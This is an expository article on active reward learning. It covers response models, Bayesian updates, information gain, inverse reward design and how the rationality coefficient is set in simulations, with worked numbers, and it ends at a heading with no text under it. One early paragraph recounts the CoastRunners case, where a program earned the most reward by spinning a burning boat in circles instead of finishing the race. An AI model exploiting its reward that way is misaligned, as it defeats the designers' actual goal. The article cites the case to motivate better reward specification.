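# Modelling human responses to queries in active reward learning when no user study is run

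## Background: learning a reward by asking questions

Active reward learning is a family of methods in which a program learns what a person wants from a machine by asking that person questions. A typical question shows two options, such as two flights or two paths for a robot arm, and asks which is better. From the answers, the program infers a reward function, which gives higher numbers to options the person likes more. The methods are called "active" because the program chooses the questions itself, so that it can learn the reward function from a small number of answers.

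Inferring a reward from people's answers requires an assumption about how people answer. Someone who prefers flight A may click on flight B out of haste. Every method of this kind therefore has a response model, which is the assumed probability of each answer given a particular reward. Researchers can fit this model to real people's answers, but often they have none, so they assume the model and also test the method on simulated answers.

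### Why ask instead of writing the reward by hand

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, designers usually write the reward function themselves, and it is easy to get wrong. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) describes an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The goal was to finish the race, but the program earned the most reward by spinning its boat in a circle, on fire and hitting other boats.

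*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a milder case. Alice is setting up an assistant that books flights. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function penalises only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one while she was watching, and on a later trip it books one.

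A well-chosen question would have exposed the gap: would Alice take a $6 overnight flight over an $8 daytime one? (In the paper she chooses between reward functions that lead to those flights, not between the flights themselves.)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of other ways to learn what a person wants. A person can demonstrate the task, but good demonstrations are not always available, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A person can also score each action with a number, but consistent scoring is hard. Picking the better of two options is easier. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT also use comparisons, with two replies to a prompt in place of two flights.

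### Query, answer, update

The learner starts with a set of candidates for the person's true reward and a probability for each. The smallest case has two flights, A and B, and two candidates, R1 and R2. R1 assigns a value of 2 to flight A and 1 to flight B, while R2 assigns 1 to A and 2 to B. Before the person answers any questions, there is no reason to favour either candidate, so each gets probability 0.5.

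The learner now puts a query Q to the person, meaning a question together with the answers on offer: "A or B?" The person gives an answer, q. Bayes' rule turns the old probabilities into new ones:

$$P(R \mid q, Q) = \frac{P(q \mid Q, R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(q \mid Q, R')\,P(R')}$$

The update multiplies the probability of each candidate by the probability of this answer under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probabilities become the starting point for the next query.

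The term P(q | Q, R) is the response model. According to *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (2023), most work on active querying uses the Boltzmann model for this term. For two options, the Boltzmann model is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952.

$$P(A \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

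The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the modelled person picks the better option. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for methods that learn from preferences, that choice is random at β = 0 and becomes faultless as β goes to infinity. Between these extremes, mistakes are common when the options are close in value and rare when they are far apart.

The two values enter the formula only through their difference, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of a reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For example, adding 10 to the value of every flight leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling β.

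Now the numbers. With β = 1, a person whose true reward is R1 picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If R2 is the true reward, the probability of A is 0.27. Suppose the person answers A. The products are 0.5 × 0.73 for R1 and 0.5 × 0.27 for R2, and after rescaling R1 stands at 0.73. A further answer of the same strength in favour of R1, on some other pair of flights, would raise it to 0.88; one against it would bring it back to 0.5. (Asking about A and B again is a poor way to get that second answer. The person will probably just repeat the first one, while the formula treats every answer as a fresh draw.)

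With β = 3, the probability of A under R1 is 0.95, so the one answer raises the probability of R1 to 0.95. The person gave the same answer in both cases, and only the experimenter's assumption about their reliability changed. A wrong β can therefore mislead the learner even when the rest of the formula is right.

### What a query is worth

To choose between queries, the learner needs to put a value on an answer before it arrives. The usual measure is expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward if the response model is correct:

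$$\text{EIG}(Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[H(q \mid Q, R)\big]$$

Here H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, a measure of unpredictability in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is the entropy of the answer as the learner predicts it now. The second is the entropy that would remain if the learner knew the true reward, averaged over the candidate rewards. This remaining entropy comes from the person's unreliability, so learning more about the reward cannot remove it.

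In the flight example, A and B are equally likely answers at the outset, so the first term is 1 bit. Under either candidate reward, the two answers have probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, so the second term is their entropy, 0.84 bits, and the query is worth 0.16 bits. At β = 3, the second term falls to 0.28 bits and the query is worth 0.72 bits. Ghosal and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), write the same quantity as the expected shift from the old probabilities to the new ones, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the first case this also gives 0.16 bits, because the learner's uncertainty about R1 and R2 falls from 1 bit to 0.84 bits after either answer.

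A worse query would be "A or C?", where C is a flight with value 0 under both candidates. A is the more likely answer under both, with probability 0.88 under R1 and 0.73 under R2. At β = 1 this query is worth less than 0.03 bits, so the learner should ask about A and B instead.

The second term of the formula lowers a question's score when the person would be unsure how to answer it. Without that penalty, a rule that favours the least predictable answer could ask a person to choose between two identical flights, and their choice would reveal nothing about their preferences. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that an older criterion, volume removal, has this flaw, because a query made of identical options attains its maximum. Their example is a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking a person to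 choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would cut the range in half, but nobody can answer that question. Information gain avoids such questions only as far as the response model predicts which ones people find hard.

Even a perfect answer to a choice between two options yields at most 1 bit of information, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues note in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020). Mindermann and colleagues used a million candidate rewards in most of their experiments. Identifying one candidate among a million takes about 20 bits, which requires at least 20 perfect two-way answers, or about 125 if each answer yields only 0.16 bits.

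Finding the best whole sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general, so learners pick one query at a time. Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The learner subtracts a penalty, for example for the person's time, from each query's information gain, and ends the session once even the best remaining query has a negative value.

### Regret

A learner can have low uncertainty and still be wrong, so what ultimately matters is regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. After the answer A, the learner books flight A. If R1 is the true reward, the regret is 0. If R2 is the true reward, the person gets a flight worth 1 when they could have had one worth 2, so the regret is 1. With β = 1, the expected regret is 0.27, down from 0.5 before the question. This calculation again assumes that the response model is correct.

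Mindermann and colleagues measured regret by letting the learner plan with its average inferred reward in 100 new environments. One of their results shows why measuring entropy alone is not enough. They gave the simulated person a true reward that included interactions between features, but gave the learner only candidate rewards without interactions. The learner's uncertainty became low while its regret stayed high. It had become confident in a wrong reward, and this could not be detected from its own probabilities.

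### Three jobs for one formula

A full active learner uses the response model to interpret answers, through Bayes' rule, and to choose queries, through the information gain. When no user study is run, the response model is also used to produce the answers. The experimenter specifies a true reward, hides it from the learner, and has a program, called a simulated respondent, answer each query by drawing from the response model.

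Mindermann and colleagues did this with the learner's own formula, setting β to 0.5 for both the simulated human and the learner. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) also generates answers with the Boltzmann formula and tunes β so that about 95% of them agree with the true reward, the same reliability as the β = 3 traveller above.

An experiment like that of Mindermann and colleagues is a fair test of the mathematics. If the learner cannot recover the reward when its assumption about the respondent is exactly true, something is wrong with the inference or the choice of queries. The experiment gives no evidence about how people answer, because the assumption is true by construction.

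The loop has changed little since. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use Bayes' rule, the Bradley-Terry formula and information gain to teach a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. They give each feature of the task its own β. When the robot tells the person to attend to one feature, such as the distance to a bystander, the learner sets β for all the others to zero. The simulated respondent ignores those other features. They then ran a study with 12 people, and the explanations improved the inferred reward. But one participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the rest, and another preferred to balance the features. Setting the other βs to zero does not fit people who answer this way, because they still give those features some weight.

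### Why the people are often missing

Many papers include no such study. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on anyone but the studies' own authors.

The most obvious reason to simulate answers is cost, which *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) states as its reason for using synthetic data. Muslimani and Taylor compared four algorithms in nine environments with simulated answers, using five runs each, but their study with 16 people covered only one algorithm in two environments. They chose those two because 40 to 48 answers were enough, and each trial still took 1 to 1.5 hours.

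Research on people also needs ethics approval, which Muslimani and Taylor obtained, as did Merker and colleagues. Simulations do not need it. The checklist for papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, includes a question about ethics approval, and *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), where all the experiments are simulations, answers that it does not apply. Relying on simulations alone can be reasonable for a first look at an idea. Mindermann and colleagues call their work a conceptual investigation and leave it to later studies to find out how accurately real designers answer.

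The last reason would apply even if participants cost nothing. Nobody can directly observe a person's true reward, so with real people there is nothing to compute regret against. Lee and colleagues built their benchmark on simulated respondents partly for this reason. A user study can get round the problem by assigning the reward, as Merker and colleagues did when they told participants the four objectives and showed them examples of good behaviour. Such a study tests how people answer queries when given a reward, but not whether the method would recover what they themselves want.

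### What stays unknown

Without a user study, nobody has checked whether people answer as the formula predicts, or whether a method that performs best in simulation would also perform best with people. Existing comparisons of human and synthetic answers give mixed results. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games. On most games, programs trained on human answers did about as well as, or slightly worse than, those trained on the same number of synthetic answers, and often about as well as those trained on 40% fewer synthetic answers. On Qbert, the program trained on human answers did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

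*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study in which eight people rated the behaviour of simulated robots. They often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned nearly the same reward, which the simulated raters never did. Final performance was still only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues found that synthetic answers were a good substitute for human ones only in some circumstances.

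So the damage is sometimes small. But these tasks are games and simulated bodies with one obvious goal, where people have little room to want different things, so it would be rash to expect the same for flights.

The harder problem is misspecification, where no setting of the response model's parameters reproduces how people answer. A wrong β is less serious, because a right value exists and enough answers could reveal it. But suppose a traveller chooses whichever flight is listed first when two look similar. Raising or lowering β makes the modelled traveller more or less careful, but no value makes them favour the flight listed first.

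Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, found that people's internal models of how a system behaves shape the feedback they give, whether they are comparing two behaviours, correcting one or using the off switch. The Boltzmann formula has terms for the reward and β, but none for these internal models. If someone rejects a path because they wrongly expect the robot to tip over, the learner will attribute the rejection to their preferences.

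## Writing down and computing the probability of each answer

Two arguments lead to the Boltzmann formula, and they give β different meanings. In one, β follows from how much reward a person loses by choosing imperfectly. In the other, it measures noise in how the person values each option at the moment of choosing.

### Where the Boltzmann formula comes from

Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the argument from lost reward. It considers a person who settles for good-enough options, so that on average their choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount ε. With three or more options, many sets of probabilities give the same average. The principle of maximum entropy selects the least predictable set, because choosing any other would mean assuming a pattern in the person's choices that the average does not support.

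The task is then to maximise −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where the probabilities pᵢ must add up to 1 and the average reward Σ pᵢRᵢ must equal the best reward minus ε. Let β be the Lagrange multiplier on the average reward. Setting the derivative for each pᵢ to zero gives log pᵢ = βRᵢ + constant, and therefore

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}$$

Each ε corresponds to one β, and a smaller loss means a higher β. For the two flights worth 2 and 1, β = 1 corresponds to an average loss of 0.27 and β = 3 to a loss of 0.05.

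The argument from noise comes from economics, where the formula is called logit. *Logit* (2009), a chapter of a textbook on discrete choice, traces the formula's history. In 1959, Luce derived it from an axiom about choice probabilities. Marley then showed that a particular kind of noise leads to it, and McFadden proved in 1974 that only that kind does.

In this account the person gives each option a utility Uᵢ = Rᵢ + gᵢ, where gᵢ is noise, and picks the option with the highest utility. The noise terms, as Bierlaire sets out in *Derivation of the logit model*, are independent and follow the same extreme value distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution. A noise term falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−βx)). Suppose option i has noise g. It wins if every other option j has noise below Rᵢ − Rⱼ + g. Multiplying those probabilities, weighting by the density of g and integrating gives

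$$P(i) = \int \beta e^{-\beta g} \exp\Big(-e^{-\beta g}\sum_j e^{\beta(R_j - R_i)}\Big)\,dg = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{\beta(R_j-R_i)}} = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}$$

The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so at β = 1 it is larger than the difference in value between the two flights.

Learners commonly keep β fixed across queries, and only the noise argument supports this. At β = 1, a traveller loses 0.27 reward on average when two flights differ in reward by 1, but 0.14 when they differ by 3. Modelling someone whose average loss is constant would require a different β for each query.

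The noise argument has a weakness too, because some of the noise stays the same from one query to the next. In *Logit*, the noise is whatever the researcher does not know about the choice, which includes lasting preferences such as a traveller's liking for window seats.

Independent noise also implies that the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on the other options. If a website lists flight A twice, the formula at β = 1 cuts the probability of B from 0.27 to 0.16. But a traveller who notices that the two listings are the same flight has no reason to change their answer.

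### Turning other behaviour into a choice

Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to behaviour that does not look like answering a question. They call such behaviour a reward-rational choice. To model it, the experimenter has to specify the choice set C, the options that the person picked from, and a grounding function ψ. The grounding function translates each option into trajectories, the courses of action that a reward function can score. The probability of picking option c is then

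$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

where ξ is a trajectory and r the candidate reward. In the table, ξ₁ is the trajectory that the person picked, ξ_D the one they demonstrated, ξ_stop the robot's path up to the stop command followed by standing still, and ξ_go the path it would otherwise have taken. A proxy reward is the reward function that a designer writes down, which may differ from the one they have in mind.

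| What the person does | Choice set | What each option stands for | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two shown | Itself | $\frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta r(\xi_2)}}$ |
| Demonstrates the task | Every possible trajectory | Itself | $\frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_D)}}{\sum_{\xi} e^{\beta r(\xi)}}$ |
| Stops the robot | Stop, or do nothing | ξ_stop, or ξ_go | $\frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_{stop})}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_{stop})} + e^{\beta r(\xi_{go})}}$ |
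| Writes a proxy reward w | Every proxy they could have written | The behaviour that the proxy produces | $\frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\xi) \mid w])}{\sum_{w'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\xi) \mid w'])}$ |

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup past a laptop. Continuing has a reward of −2 under candidate R1 and 1 under R2, while standing still has a reward of 0 under both. At β = 1, the person presses stop with probability 0.88 under R1 and 0.27 under R2, so a stop command raises the probability of R1 from 0.5 to 0.77. Leaving the robot alone is also an answer, and it raises the probability of R2.

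The probability of a choice depends on the options the person passed over as well as the one they took. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot that never moves obeys perfectly. But someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so, and the formula accounts for this because the denominator includes the other instructions they could have given. With demonstrations and instructions, nobody observes the choice set, so the experimenter has to guess it and may guess wrong.

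As β goes to infinity, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must be at least as good as every other. This simplifies computation, but a single mistake by the person would permanently rule out their true reward.

### Random answers, ties and skips

The Boltzmann formula makes errors vanishingly rare once the gap in value is large. People also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to the options, such as pressing the wrong key. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are uniformly random:

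$$P(A \mid R) = 0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R(A)-R(B))}} + 0.05$$

Every answer now has a probability between 0.05 and 0.95. A single answer can therefore change the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most 19. In the plain formula with β = 1, the factor is about 22,000 when one option is better by 10 under one candidate and worse by 10 under the other. An answer to a two-option query can carry at most about 0.71 bits instead of 1. Lee and colleagues build the same kind of error into a simulated respondent by flipping its answer with a fixed probability. Flipping 5% of answers is equivalent to making 10% of them random.

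People sometimes want to answer that two options are equally good. Christiano and colleagues recorded such answers as half a vote for each clip. This works for fitting a reward because it pulls the two predicted values together, but it does not give the probability that someone will answer "equal". A learner needs that probability to compute information gain, and an experimenter needs it to simulate the answer.

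Bıyık and colleagues supply one with a threshold δ, the smallest difference that a person notices:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta + R(B) - R(A)}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

This is the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, and it follows from the noise argument if the person says "equal" whenever the two noisy utilities lie within δ of each other. Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of e^R(A) and e^R(B), multiplied by a constant ν. This treats "equal" as a third option in an ordinary Boltzmann choice. When ν = 1, the reward for that option is the average of R(A) and R(B), which is the expected reward of a coin toss between the flights.

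The next table shows these models applied to the two flights with β = 1. The last column gives the probability of R1 after the answer A, starting from a prior of 0.5.

| Model | P(A) under R1 | P(B) under R1 | P(equal) | R1 after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 0.73 | 0.27 | not offered | 0.73 |
| 10% random answers | 0.71 | 0.29 | not offered | 0.71 |
| Rao-Kupper, δ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
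| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.73 |

In the Rao-Kupper model, people tend to answer "equal" when the two flights are close, so their choices are more reliable when they do pick one. In Davidson's model, the "equal" option reduces both flights' probabilities by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that Davidson designed the model to keep this ratio, as Luce's axiom requires, and that Rao-Kupper violates the axiom. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as a gate, in which the person either declares a tie or goes on to make an ordinary Bradley-Terry choice.

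An experimenter could test which of the two models better describes human answers. They would offer the "equal" button to only half of the participants and check whether those who have it make fewer mistakes when they do pick an option.

Leaving out the tie button can also bias the learned rewards. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that people follow the Rao-Kupper model but must pick a winner, and do so at random when they see a tie. A learner that fits the plain Boltzmann formula to these answers underestimates every difference in reward. With δ = 1, a true gap of 1 shrinks by 20% to 0.80, and a gap of 5 shrinks by 9% to 4.57, so no single change in β can correct both. Their experiments used ties labelled by language models because datasets with human ties are scarce.

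People may also decline to answer. Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that raters could not compare. This doesn't change the posterior if the probability of a skip is the same under every candidate reward, because that probability cancels out in Bayes' rule. But if people skip when two options are close in value, dropping the skip discards evidence that they are close. Even uninformative skips should affect the choice of queries, because a question that people skip 40% of the time has only 60% of the expected information gain it would have if they always answered.

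### Preferences that follow regret

When the options are clips of a robot's behaviour, the experimenter also has to decide what makes one clip better than another. The usual model adds up the reward earned within the clip, a quantity called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far the behaviour departs from the best possible decisions. They call this the regret of the clip, which is separate from the regret of a learner that acts on a wrong reward. When actions have certain outcomes, the formula is

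$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

where σ is the clip and V*(s) is the most reward obtainable from situation s onwards. The probability of preferring one clip is again a Boltzmann choice, with minus the regret in place of the reward.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches its goal. Two clips, each two steps long, both have a partial return of −2. The first consists of the best possible steps and has a regret of 0, while the second leads away from the goal and has a regret of 4. The partial-return model predicts that people split evenly between the clips. At β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first.

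For a single flight booking the two models coincide, because both options start from the same situation and the task ends with the choice.

Knox and colleagues also prove that answers based on partial return can lack information the learner needs. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a gamble gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the 11 were a 9. A person who compares outcomes without error gives the same answers in both cases, preferring winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. Similarly, adding a constant to the reward for every step does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can turn a penalty for delay into a reward for never finishing.

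Their evidence about people comes from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers learned to judge a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model by its average prediction loss on answers not used for fitting. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while the partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses mean that the two models typically gave a probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively, to the answer the person chose.

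The regret model has the lower loss, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Two other results also favour the regret model. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people favoured clips that ended in a better position than they began. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when trained on roughly 18 to 90 answers, although both models always did so with 180 or more. These results come from one task, with a reward that the researchers had taught to the participants.

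*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that partial return remains attractive because it makes learning simpler. The regret model requires V* for every candidate reward, which means working out the best behaviour again for each one. Knox and colleagues avoid this by storing a set of policies (rules for acting) and the total of each feature that each policy collects on average. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, applying the same weights to a policy's stored totals and adding them up gives its value without new planning. The highest value among the stored policies is used as an estimate of V*.

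### The cost of the denominator

Computation becomes much harder when the choice set is large. A robot that can move in four directions for 20 steps has about a trillion possible sequences of moves, and the likelihood of one demonstration includes a sum over all of them. Jeon and colleagues list approximations that replace this sum with a simpler function around the demonstrated path or with a weighted sample of paths.

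Proxy rewards are more expensive still. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that crosses grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava, because the training environment contains none. Inverse reward design (IRD) treats her reward function as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi})}{Z(w^*)}, \qquad Z(w^*) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\phi_{w'})\,dw'$$

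Here w* holds the weights of her true reward, w̃ holds the weights of the proxy she wrote, and φ̃ holds the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. Any weight on lava leads to the same behaviour in that environment, so the robot remains uncertain about lava and can avoid it when it appears.

The learner cannot ignore the normalising constant Z, because it differs between candidates. If the learner left Z out, a candidate that gives an extra 10 points to every possible behaviour would look more likely regardless of what the engineer wrote.

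But computing Z means integrating over all the proxies she could have written, and the learner must plan a policy for each one to find its φ. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z in two ways. The first replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies, which worked better when they added the candidate to the sample. The second sums over trajectories instead of proxies, as if the engineer had given β demonstrations with the features φ̃. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, also estimates Z by random sampling.

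### How AIRD makes it cheap

Active inverse reward design (AIRD), which Mindermann and colleagues illustrate with Alice's flight assistant, makes the choice set smaller. Alice picks the best reward function from a short list of, say, five instead of writing one from scratch, so Z becomes a sum of five terms. The learner can compute this sum exactly because it supplied the list.

The program builds the lists from a pool of proxies that it draws at random before the first query. In the main test of this kind of query, the pool held 100 proxies. Such a small pool loses less than one might expect, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The candidates for Alice's true reward form a separate and much larger set, so the program can infer a reward that was never on any list.

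The program then plans once for each proxy in the pool and stores a sample of the resulting trajectories. To find how good a proxy is under a candidate reward, it scores the proxy's stored trajectories with that candidate and averages the scores. The program therefore does all hundred rounds of planning at the start and reuses the stored trajectories for every later query and candidate.

With a finite set of candidates, the learner can keep one probability for each and apply Bayes' rule exactly. For a million candidates and a choice set of five proxies, each update requires computing five million likelihood terms. With a million proxies in the choice set, as in full IRD, it would require a trillion.

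What remains is choosing the list. There are about 75 million ways to pick five proxies from 100, so the program builds the list one proxy at a time, each time adding the one that increases the expected information gain most. That takes at most about 500 evaluations. It also estimates each information gain from a sample of candidates instead of the full million. With M candidates drawn from the current probabilities, the estimate in the form that Bıyık and colleagues derive is

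$$\text{EIG}(Q) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{q}\sum_{R} P(q \mid Q, R)\,\log_2 \frac{M\,P(q \mid Q, R)}{\sum_{R'}P(q \mid Q, R')}$$

For the two flights, a sample containing R1 and R2 once each gives 0.16 bits at β = 1, the same as the exact calculation. Mindermann and colleagues used 5,000 samples and report that far fewer also work.

In another kind of AIRD query, Alice can set the weights of a few features while the program fixes the others. She might move a slider for the overnight penalty and watch which flight the assistant picks. To keep Z finite, the program allows only a few positions on each slider. Three sliders with three positions each, for example, give 27 reward functions. These queries do need new planning, because the program also searches for the best values of the fixed weights. Even the slowest settings took a few seconds per query on one graphics processor.

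### What AIRD's simulations found

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the program picks from 100 flights with 20 random features each. In the second, it moves around a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Each run lasted 20 queries, with up to a million candidate rewards.

The experiment comparing short lists with full IRD used randomly drawn lists of various sizes and only 10,000 candidate reward functions, since full IRD was not feasible with more. The longest lists did best on the first query, but after as few as five queries, short lists had lower regret than full IRD repeated the same number of times. The answer to every full IRD query is the best reward function overall, which adds little once the learner knows the best behaviour in training. A short list without the best option forces a choice between inferior ones, which is how the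 learner finds out about overnight flights.

In a separate test with lists of five proxies, actively chosen queries clearly beat random ones. Building each list one proxy at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random lists.

The simulated designer used the same likelihood as the learner, with the same β of 0.5. Its answers were less noisy than this β might suggest. The weights ranged from −9 to 9 over 20 features, so two flights drawn at random typically differ in reward by about 26 points. Over randomly drawn pairs, the simulated designer would pick the worse flight only about 3% of the time.

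Longer lists also gave lower total regret over the actively chosen queries, but the simulation assumed that people choose as well from a long list as from a short one. Mindermann and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and expect real designers to be more accurate with short lists, which a user study could test.

Even perfect answers to queries about behaviour in the training environment cannot reveal the weight of a feature that never appears there, such as lava. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) collects the environments that a robot meets in use and puts the same query to the person separately in each. The queries can then cover new features, but this requires planning in every environment. Until the robot has learned the new features' weights, it favours paths whose reward is nearly the same under all the likely candidate weights.

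### Neural reward models

A learner can represent its uncertainty as a list of candidate rewards when the reward has 20 weights, but it needs another method when the reward is a neural network with thousands or more. The usual method is an ensemble of several networks trained separately on the same answers. Christiano and colleagues asked about the pairs of clips on which their ensemble disagreed most, and found that this sometimes did worse than asking about random pairs.

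*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) keeps a single network and tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions of its weight space. Its method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on a few answers and finds the 200 main directions in which the weights change. It then maintains a Gaussian distribution over the space these directions define, updates it after each answer, and draws 100 networks from it to estimate information gain with the formula above. For a network of 5,000 weights, working in 200 dimensions reduces the covariance matrix from 25 million entries to 40,000.

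The update uses an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line around the current estimate and assumes a constant amount of noise. This changes the response model. An answer that contradicts a confident prediction would cause a large revision under the exact formula, but it changes the estimate very little under the approximation because the line is almost flat at that point. The effect is much the same as in the model with 10% random answers, where such an answer is probably a slip.

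Zhou and Biyik compared the method with an ensemble and three other approximations on 12 control tasks, with 60 queries each. The method predicted held-out answers at least as well as the alternatives. It ran about five times faster than the ensemble and more than 40 times faster than a method that samples the weights of the network's last layer. It also had the lowest calibration error on the one task where they checked whether the predicted probabilities matched the frequencies of the answers.

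Those answers were synthetic, sampled using the Bradley-Terry formula. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers instead, none of the five methods predicted them well. They attribute the poor predictions to differences between the workers, which a single Gaussian centred on one reward cannot represent.

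## Setting the noise level before anyone has answered

Every model in the last section contains β, and without human answers the experimenter has to guess its value. Ghosal and colleagues found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier researchers often either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or picked one value by rule of thumb and used it for every kind of question.

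### From choices to a gap in reward

In the Boltzmann formula for two options, the log-odds of an answer (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other answer's) equal β times the difference in reward. A learner infers the difference in reward by dividing the log-odds it observes by the β it assumes.

Suppose that, at equal prices, Alice picks a daytime flight over an overnight one 73% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that the daytime flight is worth 1 more to her, while a learner that assumes β = 3 infers that it is worth 0.33 more. Both predict her answers equally well, so asking more questions at equal prices would never show which is right.

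Then the airline raises the price of the daytime flight by 0.5, on a scale that both learners know. The first learner computes the flight's net benefit over the red-eye as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and books it. The second computes 0.33 − 0.5 = −0.17 and books the red-eye. If Alice's β is really 1, the second learner's choice has a regret of 0.5, as would the choice of any learner that assumes a β above 2. If her β is 3, the first learner is wrong, because it pays 0.5 to avoid a flight that bothers her by only 0.33.

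*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), which combines preference queries with payments, derives the size of this error. If β̂ is the assumed value and β the true one, the inferred gap is off by

$$\frac{|\hat\beta - \beta|}{\hat\beta} \times \text{the true gap}$$

For the second learner, that is 2/3 of 1, or 0.67. Guessing β too high can at worst shrink the gap to zero, but guessing too low can exaggerate it without limit. With an assumed β of 0.1, the learner would pay almost 10 to avoid a red-eye that Alice would pay 1 to avoid.

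### Why the number means nothing on its own

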